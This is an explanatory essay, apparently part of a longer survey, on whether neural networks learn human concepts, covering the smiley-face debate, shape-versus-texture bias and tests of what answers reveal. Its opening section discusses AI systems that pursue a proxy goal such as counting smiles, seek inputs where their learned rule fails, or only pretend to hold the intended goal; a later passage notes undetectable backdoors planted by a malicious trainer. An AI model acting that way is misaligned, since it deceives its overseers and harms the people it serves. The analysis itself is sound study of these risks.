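Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a tiny smiley face from an ordinary smiling face. In the discussion of his essay, he argued that the hard part is deciding whether an unusual case should count. The smile of someone with severe burns also differs from an ordinary one, and knowing that both cases are unusual is not enough to conclude that the burned person's smile should count and the smiley face should not. The examples do not settle it either, because many rules fit them. An apple, he pointed out, is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic good, and a system could generalise from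 it in any of those ways.

This is the same problem as in the HappyFaces dataset, where the face and the word both fitted every label. A classifier with the wrong rule mislabels some pictures, but a system that acts on the wrong rule seeks out the cases where that rule fails.

### The dispute over generated faces

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, used faces to argue for the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky had written that human values are fragile, meaning that a future built on all of them but one (boredom, say) could be nearly worthless. Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks normal, yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs do not leave out the nose. As evidence, she included eight faces, without cherry-picking, from a website that generates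 portraits of people who do not exist. Children leave out the nose when drawing from memory, and someone might similarly leave out boredom when writing down human values by hand, which nobody now plans to do.

Grace also treats this as a matter of degree. People's values differ, and most people do not regard a future shaped by someone else's values as a catastrophe. A learned goal therefore only has to be close enough, and more data should bring it closer. Grace allows for an exception if training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to have the intended goal, because its real goal could be almost anything.

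Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied briefly on Twitter, and a colleague copied his reply into the online discussion of the essay. On faces he wrote only "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He was referring to the highest-scoring image, whereas Grace had shown typical ones.

Several commenters objected that face generators do not look for a maximum. The website's program turns a list of random numbers into a portrait, and has learned to make portraits distributed roughly like its training photographs. In the one-dimensional example, it would produce values around 4. One commenter set all the random numbers to their central value, which is the closest such a program comes to a "most likely" face, and got an ordinary human face.

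The reply was that sampling is the wrong comparison for a system with a goal. A program that writes typical essays is of little use to someone who wants an excellent one. They need a reliable measure of how good an essay is, even for the strangest essays a search produces. One commenter who agreed added that people avoid maximising a face classifier's score precisely because they know the result would look terrible, which was Soares's point.

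Both sides are right about the programs they have in mind, and the two can even be halves of one system. The generator behind the website belongs to a family that trains alongside a second network, the discriminator, whose job is to tell real photographs from generated ones. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) studied the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a popular model of this type. Its scores varied systematically with colour and brightness, in ways that affected perceived gender and race. So a generator can make convincing faces although the network that helped to train it gives points for things that have nothing to do with being a face. (A discriminator is also a poor measure of face-likeness for another reason, since its task is to recognise real photographs, and not faces as such.)

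### Combining a score with typicality

Diffusion models can do some of both. They make pictures by removing noise step by step, and they can combine a model of what pictures usually look like with a score for how well a picture matches what the user wants. One commenter in the exchange suggested that future AI systems might plan in the same way, by generating realistic courses of action and steering them towards good ones. The system would then never search freely through all possible inputs for the highest score.

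In the one-dimensional example, such a system might choose the $x$ that maximises

$$\lambda\, s(x) - \frac{(x-4)^2}{2},$$

where the second term penalises distance from a typical face and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the score. The best choice is $x = 4 + 4\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ this is 4.4, a normal face. With $\lambda = 1$ it is 8, four standard deviations from the average. The penalty prevents nonsense only while the score's weight is low, and a low weight also limits how far the result can improve on what is typical. The commenter who proposed planning by diffusion acknowledged something similar: in existing planners of this kind, giving the score more weight produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

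Caricature generators involve a milder version of the same trade-off. *CaricHarmony* (2026) describes a diffusion model with one score for keeping a person's identity and another for following the shapes in an exaggerated sketch. Giving more weight to identity and less to the sketch produces a better likeness that follows the sketch less closely. With well-chosen weights, the caricatures stay recognisable even when the sketch is far from an ordinary face. Users can see when a picture goes wrong and adjust the weights, which would be much harder with a plan whose results are years away.

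A critic of the diffusion proposal argued that the approach works for faces because faces are common in the training pictures. He predicted that a model trained on every kind of picture except faces, then steered towards faces by a classifier, would produce something nightmarish. He thought the futures people would most want may also be unlike anything in the data. An experiment could test his prediction about pictures, but it would not show whether good futures are as unusual as he thinks.

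### Whether training can fix the highest scores

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis accepts Grace's observation and adds that language models put English adjectives in the customary order although nobody programmed the rule or needed to know it. Leaving out one crucial thing therefore looks less likely than it did in 2008. But a rule for judging actions that is right about nearly all natural inputs would still be unsafe to use as the target of an enormous search through unnatural ones. Davis therefore thinks a good deal depends on how robust learned rules can become.

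The essay quotes a 2018 exchange on this question between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another leading AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to keep producing "weird squiggles" in the learned rule, special inputs on which the rule fails, and thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly just takes a larger network and more data than classifying most pictures correctly. Given enough of both, he thought adversarial training would probably work against such alterations, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

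Davis cautiously sides with Christiano. One reason is an experiment by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who adversarially trained a network on handwritten digits. Changing this network's answers took much larger alterations, and many of them made sense to people. For example, the search deleted part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4 or a 7. The other reason is Gaziv and colleagues' finding that changes computed on such networks also change what people see.

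These experiments are too limited to support the argument fully, because both kept the search within a fixed distance of a real picture. A system searching for the best outcome has no such limit. One reader of Davis's essay similarly objected that adversarial training requires a list of the changes an adversary may make and a correct label for each changed input, and nobody can supply either for a superintelligence that is rearranging the world. Reznik and colleagues later found that adversarially trained networks often disagree with people on pictures far from ordinary photographs, which also makes the 2024 evidence look less encouraging.

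The best answer so far to Soares's challenge is mixed. Searches on ordinary classifiers mostly end in static or repeated patterns. Gaziv and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to produce animals from noise, and viewers could usually pick the right name for them. Adversarial training has clearly improved how the high-scoring images look, but it has not made them reliably good.

### Knowing a concept and pursuing it

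Image experiments can test the second premise, about the highest-scoring inputs, and they support it for most networks researchers have examined. But each result applies to one network and one search method. A search that finds only convincing faces may have missed a stranger image that scores higher.

A classifier cannot test the first premise, which is about what AI systems do with a score, because a classifier does not pursue anything. Grace also doubts this premise. A system could reliably tidy a house with a huge number of fixed reactions to particular situations, without tending to look for new and extreme ways to tidy it. People may also prefer to buy such systems if all-out maximisers keep producing unpleasant surprises.

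The commenters also disagreed about what the smiley-face story was meant to show. One said he had spent a decade explaining that a superintelligence would know what people value but would not care. Another pointed to Yudkowsky's essay, which describes the real problem as how to communicate the boundaries of a category like "good" when no set of training examples can fully mark them out. Grace's faces are evidence against the second worry, because they show that networks learn complicated human concepts from examples better than many people expected in 2008. They have no bearing on the first, because a system could have an excellent concept of happiness, use it to predict what people will do, and still choose its actions by counting smiles. Yudkowsky also made this point against Hibbard, arguing that a machine that can tell smiles from happiness will still keep producing smiles if smiles are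 its goal.

In Hibbard's design, the learned recogniser is the goal, so testing its concept would test what the machine pursues. Most systems are less simple. Suppose a company trains a household robot with a smile detector as its source of reward. Asking the robot whether a painted smile means that someone is happy would test its knowledge, and it may well answer correctly. Testing the detector on painted smiles would show what the training rewards. It would still not show what the robot pursues, because the robot may have learned some other goal that earned the same rewards during training.

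## Shape and texture as rival cues

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both support the label "cat", so the label does not show which one a network used. A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used such images in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to argue that convolutional networks classify mainly by texture, whereas people classify by shape. This became one of the best-known claims about how machine vision differs from human vision, but later experiments have narrowed it considerably.

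### Global shape, local shape and texture

Global shape is an object's outline and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape is the contour of a single part, such as an ear or a wheel. Texture is a pattern with the same statistical properties throughout a region, so one patch of elephant skin looks much like the next.

The boundary between shape and texture depends on scale. A single bottle has a shape, but Geirhos and colleagues count a photograph of many bottles side by side as a texture. They needed such pictures because few man-made objects have a distinctive surface. Each bottle in the picture still has a neck and shoulders, so the texture is full of local shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, define texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat. The two wheels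 of a bicycle are hard to classify under this definition because they repeat but are also part of the bicycle's shape.

### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing texture altogether. They showed the same objects to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, as photographs, black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on drawings. But they had never trained on drawings, so they may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar.

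The researchers therefore made conflict images that look more like photographs, using a technique called style transfer, which relies on a trained network's internal activity. Let $F_i(p)$ be how strongly feature $i$ responds at position $p$. The program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its values of $F_i(p)$ resemble those of the cat photograph and its sums

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

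resemble those of the elephant skin. $G_{ij}$ is large when features $i$ and $j$ tend to occur together. It adds up all positions, so it does not record where they occur. The result has the layout of the cat and the surface of the elephant.

The source pictures were ten objects and three textures for each of 16 classes, and all four networks had classified every one of them correctly. The researchers made 1,280 combinations and excluded from the analysis the 80 in which shape and texture belonged to the same class. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right answer. The percentages in the table include only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

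| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| people | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

For one image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's three most confident answers were Indian elephant, lemur and black swan. In another experiment, the researchers asked different people to ignore the shape and name the texture. These people still often named the shape, so people find it hard to suppress their preference for shape even when they try.

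### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the training pictures caused the preference for texture by repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. An object in these pictures keeps its shape, but its texture no longer indicates its class. A ResNet-50 trained on them gave the shape answer 81% of the time, so the same network design can learn to answer by shape.

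The paper's full title also says that increasing shape bias improves accuracy, but the results for the paper's own networks give little support for this. The table shows each network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and its share of shape answers. For the last two networks, the share of shape answers comes from later measurements by Kim and colleagues.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Shape answers | ImageNet accuracy |
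|---|---|---|
| photographs | 22% | 76.1% |
| stylised pictures | 81% | 60.2% |
| both | 37% | 74.6% |
| both, then photographs again | 23% | 76.7% |

The only version that beat the ordinary network was also clearly better at locating objects in a standard detection test, but it had lost almost all of its extra preference for shape in the last round of training. Training on stylised pictures therefore helped, but probably not because it strengthened the preference for shape.

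The claim about robustness has better support. The network trained only on stylised pictures had a strong shape bias, and it performed better under noise and most other distortions, though worse under blur. However, it had also trained on far more varied surfaces, which might explain the improvement equally well.

### A network that sees only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot use global shape at all. Their BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that computes the evidence $e_c(p)$ for class $c$ from each small patch $p$ separately. The class score is the average over all $N$ patches,

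$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} e_c(p).$$

The formula ignores where a patch is and what surrounds it. A picture of five loose wheels would therefore give BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

Using patches only 17 pixels wide from photographs 224 pixels wide, BagNet ranked the correct class among its top five for 80.5% of the photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, it did so for 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Some of the patches that gave the most evidence were not part of the object. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch one tend to hold it up for the camera.

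BagNet's accuracy shows that a network can classify most ImageNet photographs without using global shape, so training on them does little to make a network learn it. That accuracy does not show that ordinary networks work the same way. Brendel and Bethge's best evidence that they do comes from VGG-16, which scored 90.1% on normal photographs and 79.4% on versions with the global shape scrambled. People found the scrambled versions much harder to recognise. But the scrambling program was designed to preserve the statistics of features inside such a network, so the test favoured VGG-16. In a separate test, deeper networks combined information from distant parts of a picture more than VGG-16 did.

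BagNet is also not a pure texture classifier, because a patch of 33 by 33 pixels can contain local shapes such as an eye, a beak or a typewriter key.

### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The usual summary of a cue-conflict test is the shape bias,

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ and $n_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither do not affect it.

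In an example from Kim and colleagues, one network classifies 8% of images by shape and 2% by texture, while another classifies 80% by shape and 20% by texture. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the first network's answers match neither cue in 90% of images. The score can also rise without any improvement in the use of shape. If a network's shape answers stay at 8% of images while its texture answers fall from 8% to 2%, its shape bias rises from 50% to 80%.

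Answers that match neither cue are common. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the top answer matched the shape for 4% of the original conflict images and the texture for 21%. They object that the usual analysis considers only the 16 classes in the test, which can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Restricting the classes affects these accuracy figures much more than it affects ResNet-50's shape bias, which is 22% with 16 classes and just under 20% with all 1,000.

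### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

A conflict test also does not show how much a network needs each cue in ordinary pictures. Suppose a network adds 2 points to a class's score for detecting its shape and 3 points for detecting its texture. A cat with elephant skin gets 2 points as a cat and 3 as an elephant, so the network always answers by texture and its shape bias is 0%. Yet it still recognises a normal cat with the texture removed, because "cat" has 2 points and every other class has none. Swapping the 2 and the 3 would raise the shape bias to 100% without making the network depend more on shape.

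Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore measured how much accuracy a network loses without a cue. They also had three complaints about the original images and procedure:

- The texture cues contain colour and local shape. One image of a boat with a "chair" texture contains recognisable parts of chairs.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does.
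- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each class's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

An experiment in the original paper supports the complaint about the background. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Nobody has established how much the icons affected people's answers. Burgert and colleagues used written class names instead, but did not repeat the conflict test.

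They instead altered 800 photographs from 16 classes. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that 20 people and several networks kept.

| Observer | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape |
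|---|---|---|---|
| people | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| vision transformer | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, not texture. With modern training, the same design kept more than twice as much accuracy on the small tiles, and CLIP came close to people in every column. The way a network is trained therefore affects which cues it depends on.

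The figures for the standard network are less reliable than they look, partly because of how the test pictures were chosen. Except for some that the researchers added by hand, they were the photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Such pictures probably contain plenty of evidence for the right class, so losing one cue matters less. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept on average only 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. The choice of pictures may not explain the whole difference, because telling 1,000 classes apart is also harder than telling 16 apart. Removing local shape still did more harm than removing texture for 88% of the classes.

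The two treatments were also unequal in strength, and the weaker one would naturally do less harm. In the researchers' own measurements, a filter with nearly the same settings left about half of the texture, while shuffling 6 by 6 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape.

Small tiles also break up the global arrangement and any texture too coarse to fit in one tile. They create new edges too, as the shuffled controls for illusory faces do. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by drawing the tile boundaries onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with real shuffling. The lines alone therefore lowered accuracy a lot, though part of the drop may have occurred because they interrupted the object's contours.

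The results conflict less with the original experiment than the two papers' titles suggest. The "textures" in the conflict images contained local shapes, so a network that relied on small parts would often give the texture answer. Both experiments are consistent with a network that depends heavily on small details, whether those details are called texture or local shape.

The cue a network relies on also varies with the subject matter. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on other kinds of pictures, networks for satellite images relied most on texture, and networks for medical images often relied on colour. Fields and housing estates look like textures from above, so texture may well be part of the concept the network is meant to learn for those classes.

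### Outlines and surfaces in separate pictures

Kim and colleagues tested the ability to use each cue by showing it alone. They chose ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. The shape pictures show an object's contours in white on black. For the texture pictures, they cut patches from inside an object and rearranged them so that no outline remained. The set has 6,000 source pictures.

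People found these cues much easier to recognise than those in the original conflict images. Fleiss' kappa measures how much people's answers agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| | New shapes | New textures | Original shapes | Original textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people's accuracy | 99% | 87% | 78% | 42% |
| agreement (kappa) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
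| convolutional networks' accuracy | 46% | 63% | 4% | 21% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the old images, because people had to name both the shape and the texture of each one. But if people can identify the texture less than half the time, their low rate of texture answers may be partly due to not recognizing it.

For each cue, Kim and colleagues compute a network's sensitivity,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

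where $r_i$ is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking for picture $i$. If the correct class comes 1st, 2nd and 100th in three pictures, the sensitivity is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 \approx 0.50$. Unlike shape bias, this gives separate scores for shape and texture, so one can rise without the other falling.

| Network | Shape bias on conflict images | Sensitivity to shape | Sensitivity to texture |
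|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 6% | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, photographs and stylised pictures | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The BagNets are a useful check on the method. They cannot detect a whole outline and, as expected, they score badly on shape and well on texture. The bottom row illustrates the problem with ratios. Adversarial training more than tripled the network's shape bias but made the network worse at recognising shapes shown alone.

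The ordinary ResNet-50 may not use both cues equally, even though its scores for them are nearly equal. The shapes and textures come from different classes, so the scores also depend on how hard each set is. When Kim and colleagues used classes without such distinctive shapes or textures, most of the differences they had expected between training methods were no longer statistically significant.

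Kim and colleagues criticise Burgert and colleagues for neglecting low-level texture and relying on ratios. The complaint about ratios is weak, because Burgert and colleagues report a separate figure for each cue. Kim and colleagues also point out that their own measure consistently shows more preference for shape after training methods meant to encourage it, whereas the rival measure does not. Treating this as an advantage assumes that the methods work as intended, which a benchmark should help to test.

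### The same parts in a different arrangement

A network could recognise many outlines from a few local contours, such as the narrow waist of an hourglass. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) designed a test in which the parts alone don't identify the object. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. At each step, the generator improved both pictures while keeping their pieces identical.

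A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly, so random guessing among the nine classes succeeds about once in 81 pairs. A model that only detected which pieces were present would give both pictures the same answer and score zero. Recognising the new contours that form where pieces meet, without the whole shape, also seems to be insufficient, because the three BagNets can detect such contours and scored only 1% to 6%.

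| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 16.7% |
| vision transformer trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP, trained on images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The best of the 86 models approached human performance. The two transformers performed very differently despite similar ImageNet accuracy. Some of the gap may be due to the style of the pictures, which look like paintings on a grey background. A model trained on a broad range of web images has probably seen more such pictures.

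Training on stylised images and adversarial training both raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the anagram score. But Kim and colleagues found that stylised training improved the recognition of outlines, so it may teach a network to use contours without teaching it much about how the parts fit together. The anagram score also correlated much more strongly than shape bias with how far a model relies on the object instead of the background (0.76 versus 0.32).

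### Prompts and vision-language models

Vision-language models answer by texture less often than older classifiers do. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed them the original conflict images and asked which of the 16 listed classes best described each one. Their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50's 22% but below people's 96%. Many of the models contain a CLIP encoder whose own shape bias is roughly 60%, and most of the models exceeded that figure, so the encoder alone does not determine the preference.

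The wording of the question also affects the shape bias. Prompts that asked for the shape or the texture, some of them optimised by another language model, moved the bias to as low as 49% and as high as 72%. Pushing models towards texture was often easier than towards shape. Overall accuracy changed little, so the prompts had not simply made the models fail on one of the cues.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider set of seven conflicts, including foreground against background, an object against a written word, and the coarse structure of one picture against the fine detail of another. Coarse structure against fine detail is the closest of the seven to shape against texture, though not an exact match. People followed the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, compared with 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and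 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B.

Prompting changed some of the models' preferences almost completely. Gemma-4-12B followed the written word in 6.6% of its answers to a neutral question and in 98.7% when the prompt asked for the word. Asking for coarse structure had less effect, raising the share of answers that followed it only from 44.1% to 56.5%. Showing the models a few worked examples hardly ever helped.

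A prompt can only select among the information that reaches the language model, so a failed prompt does not prove that the network cannot use the cue. The researchers trained a few extra inputs for the image encoder, called steering tokens, while leaving the network's own weights unchanged. With these tokens, models followed the requested cue 87% to 99% of the time in the conflicts over foreground and over fine detail, compared with at most 68% for prompts on the same models. The extra training may have taught the models to extract information they normally would not, so the result shows only what they can do with help.

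### Preference, reliance and ability

The original claim is best supported as a description of which cue networks follow when shape and texture conflict. Older convolutional networks mostly follow the texture, or at least the small details, while people nearly always follow the shape. This does not mean that the networks need texture or cannot use shape. The clearest weakness of the standard ResNet-50 is that it is bad at recognising an object from the arrangement of its parts.

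People, too, can strongly prefer a cue without depending on it. They chose the shape in 96% of their answers to conflict images, but lost less than 4% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues broke up the global shape of ordinary photographs by dividing them into large tiles. The tiles still contained heads, wheels and handles, which were usually enough to identify the object.

The right measurement therefore depends on what one wants to predict. Whether a network will call a toy elephant in leopard print a leopard depends on its preference between shape and texture, and a shape-bias score is relevant mainly to this kind of case. Whether the network will still work with a camera that blurs fine detail depends on how much it relies on that detail. A developer who plans to use its features in a program that sorts line drawings would want to know how well it recognises outlines shown alone.

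## What answers alone cannot establish

When a network and people give the same answers to a set of unusual images, it is tempting to conclude that the network uses the features people use. Written out, the inference has three premises:

1. The network answers the test images as people do.
2. Observers who give the same answers to those images use the same features to reach them.
3. An observer that uses certain features on those images also uses them on other images.

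If all three held, the network's concept would match the human one. Each of them can fail.

### How much agreement to expect

The first premise looks like a plain observation, but even unrelated observers agree fairly often. If there are two possible answers and two observers are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then, provided their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

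If two observers are each right 95% of the time on a task with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 90.5% of images. High agreement on easy photographs therefore shows little more than that both are accurate.

Rare and ambiguous images avoid this problem, but people often disagree about them. Suppose that 60% of people give the more popular answer to each image. The best possible network, which always gives the popular answer, agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, and a network that guesses agrees 50% of the time. That gap reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after about 100 answers. If 95% of people gave the popular answer, about five answers would be enough.

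The noise ceiling is the best score possible given how much people disagree with one another. Researchers estimate it by predicting each person's answers from everyone else's. When the ceiling is barely above chance, a network can come close to it with almost any rule.

Viewers may disagree about an image because of consistent differences between them, not just noise. If half of them consistently see an untidy digit as a 3 and the other half see a 7, there is no single human answer for the network to match. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes how to study these differences between people by generating such images from the boundaries between a network's classes.

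### Closed and open outlines

Funke and colleagues ran an experiment in which the second premise proved unreliable, although it had seemed safe. Their images showed black lines on a grey background. Each had a main outline of three to nine straight segments, either closed or with a gap, and 10 to 25 distractors of one or two segments each. The closed and open versions of an image differed only in the main outline, so a crude cue such as overall darkness would hardly help to tell them apart. Psychologists believe that people do this by joining the segments into a whole, which requires information from distant parts of the image.

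Nineteen people saw two drawings for a tenth of a second each, one with a closed outline and one without, and correctly identified the closed one 88.4% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on 14,000 of these drawings classified single images with 99.95% accuracy. That accuracy alone does not establish that the network had learned what a closed outline is.

Funke and colleagues went on to test it on 15 variants of the drawings, without any further training.

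| Variant | ResNet-50's accuracy |
|---|---|
| more segments, no distractors, distractors with one long and one short segment, curved outlines up to 100 pixels across | still high |
| larger curved outlines, lines with hard edges | lower |
| different line widths, different line colours, dashed curved outlines | at or near chance |

The researchers reset the network's cut-off between "open" and "closed" to the best value for each variant, so a general drift towards one answer cannot explain the failures. When the lines were white, people were still right 90.5% of the time, while the network's accuracy fell almost to chance. The paper gives human results only for black lines and white lines, so it is an assumption, though a very plausible one, that people would also cope with the other variants.

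The researchers then looked for other ways to do the task. They trained a BagNet, which processes only small patches and so cannot trace a whole outline, and it reached nearly 90%. Its patch scores showed that it relied on loose line ends on short segments. Every distractor segment in the training images was about as long as a patch or longer, so a short segment with a loose end had to belong to an open main outline.

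ResNet-50 did not depend heavily on the cue that BagNet used. When Funke and colleagues ran BagNet on the 15 variants, it failed on different ones from ResNet-50. Distractors with a short segment also have the kind of loose ends BagNet relied on, and BagNet did badly on them, while ResNet-50 did well. ResNet-50's trouble with line width and colour makes it doubtful that it worked as people do. What it did use remained unknown, and Funke and colleagues add that it is just as hard to prove that the network had *not* learned the concept.

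### Rivals that nobody tries

Testing more variants would have ruled out more of the rules the network might have learned, but no finite number could have ruled out all but one. For any list of test images, some rules give the human answer on every listed image and a different answer on others, in the same way that many rules fit the same training labels.

Random sampling partly solves this problem. If a network agrees with people on all $n$ images drawn at random from some source, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees with them on less than about $3/n$ of the images from that source. With 1,000 images, that is 0.3%. This bound applies only to that source. For example, ResNet-50 made about one mistake in 2,000 on drawings like those it had trained on, but that error rate did not predict how it would respond to drawings with thicker lines.

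Testing every combination of properties is not feasible either. Twenty yes-or-no properties of a drawing (thick lines, white lines, dashes and so on) combine in $2^{20}$ ways, or just over a million. A tester who starts from one drawing and changes one property at a time covers 21 of these combinations. A network might classify drawings with thick lines or white lines correctly but fail when the lines are both thick and white. In the worst case, according to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a malicious trainer can plant deviations in a network's behavior that no feasible number of queries will find, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

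Testers also choose which properties to vary based on their own idea of the concept. Someone who thinks of closedness as a property of a whole outline will vary the outline, and probably won't consider the length of the distractors' segments. Funke and colleagues found that segment length was a cue only because they trained a network that had no access to the whole outline.

Overlooking a possible explanation can also make a tester far too confident. Suppose a tester considers only two explanations, that the network joins segments into outlines or that it measures darkness, and thinks they are equally likely. If the answers rule out darkness, the tester becomes certain that the network joins segments. If the tester had also considered the line-end rule, with the same starting probability as the other two, and it had predicted the same answers as joining segments, the tester would be only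 50% sure.

Funke and colleagues compare this bias to the way people react to Braitenberg vehicles, which follow a few simple rules but seem to observers to feel fear, aggression or love.

### Competence and performance

The opposite error is to conclude from different answers that a network lacks knowledge that people have. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warns against this using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. For example, babies let go of their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But they also have poor control of their hands, so psychologists tested what they knew by showing them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies looked longer at the floating objects, as though surprised.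 They apparently did expect unsupported objects to fall, and only their clumsiness had hidden it.

Networks and people also work under different constraints, since people's eyes blur fine detail whereas a network receives the exact pixel values. Firestone cites an experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues made adversarial examples for networks that received images through a model of the retina. An image of a cat had to be given dog-like features before several of these networks would classify it as a dog, and people who glimpsed the altered image also called it a dog. So part of the difference between people and ordinary networks came from the eye rather than from how either recognises animals.

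*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. It argues that people who study language models nearly always guard against crediting a model with an ability it lacks, but not against missing an ability it has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a missed ability. A language model that hasn't been further trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format, even though the probabilities it gives to the possible answers show the relevant ability.

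We may also overestimate human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics often judge machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. In the outline experiment, people gave the wrong answer about one time in nine.

Firestone thought that one difference between people and networks had survived fair testing, the ability to judge whether two shapes are the same. Kim, Ricci and Serre had trained nine convolutional networks on this task, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. But those networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on up to 28,000 drawings per problem. It exceeded 90% accuracy on all 23 problems in the test, including every same-or-different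 one.

Firestone mentions their work in a footnote as an inefficient, brute-force solution. This is partly fair, because with only 1,000 drawings the network did worse on same-or-different problems than on spatial ones. But adults come to the task after a lifetime of looking at things, so comparing their six examples with the network's million is not a fair test of learning speed. The later result does show that at least some convolutional networks can learn the relation.

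The outline experiment is open to a similar reading. ResNet-50 may have learned to join segments, but with line detectors that work only for the line width and colour it was trained on. Its learned concept, defined by its answers to all inputs, excludes thick-lined outlines whether or not it learned to join segments. A developer would still want to know which is true, because a few thick-lined examples might repair a network that had learned to join segments, whereas one that had never learned to would need much more training.

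This defence is easy to abuse, since one can always blame a failure on an unnamed constraint. It is credible when someone names the constraint, removes it and finds that the failure disappears, as the psychologists did with the floating objects.

### Images that divide two models

A computer can take over part of the search for revealing images. Golan and colleagues did this by looking for "controversial" images, which two models classify differently. Their full score for an image that model A should classify as $a$ and model B as $b$ is

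$$\min\{\,p_A(a),\; 1-p_A(b),\; p_B(b),\; 1-p_B(a)\,\},$$

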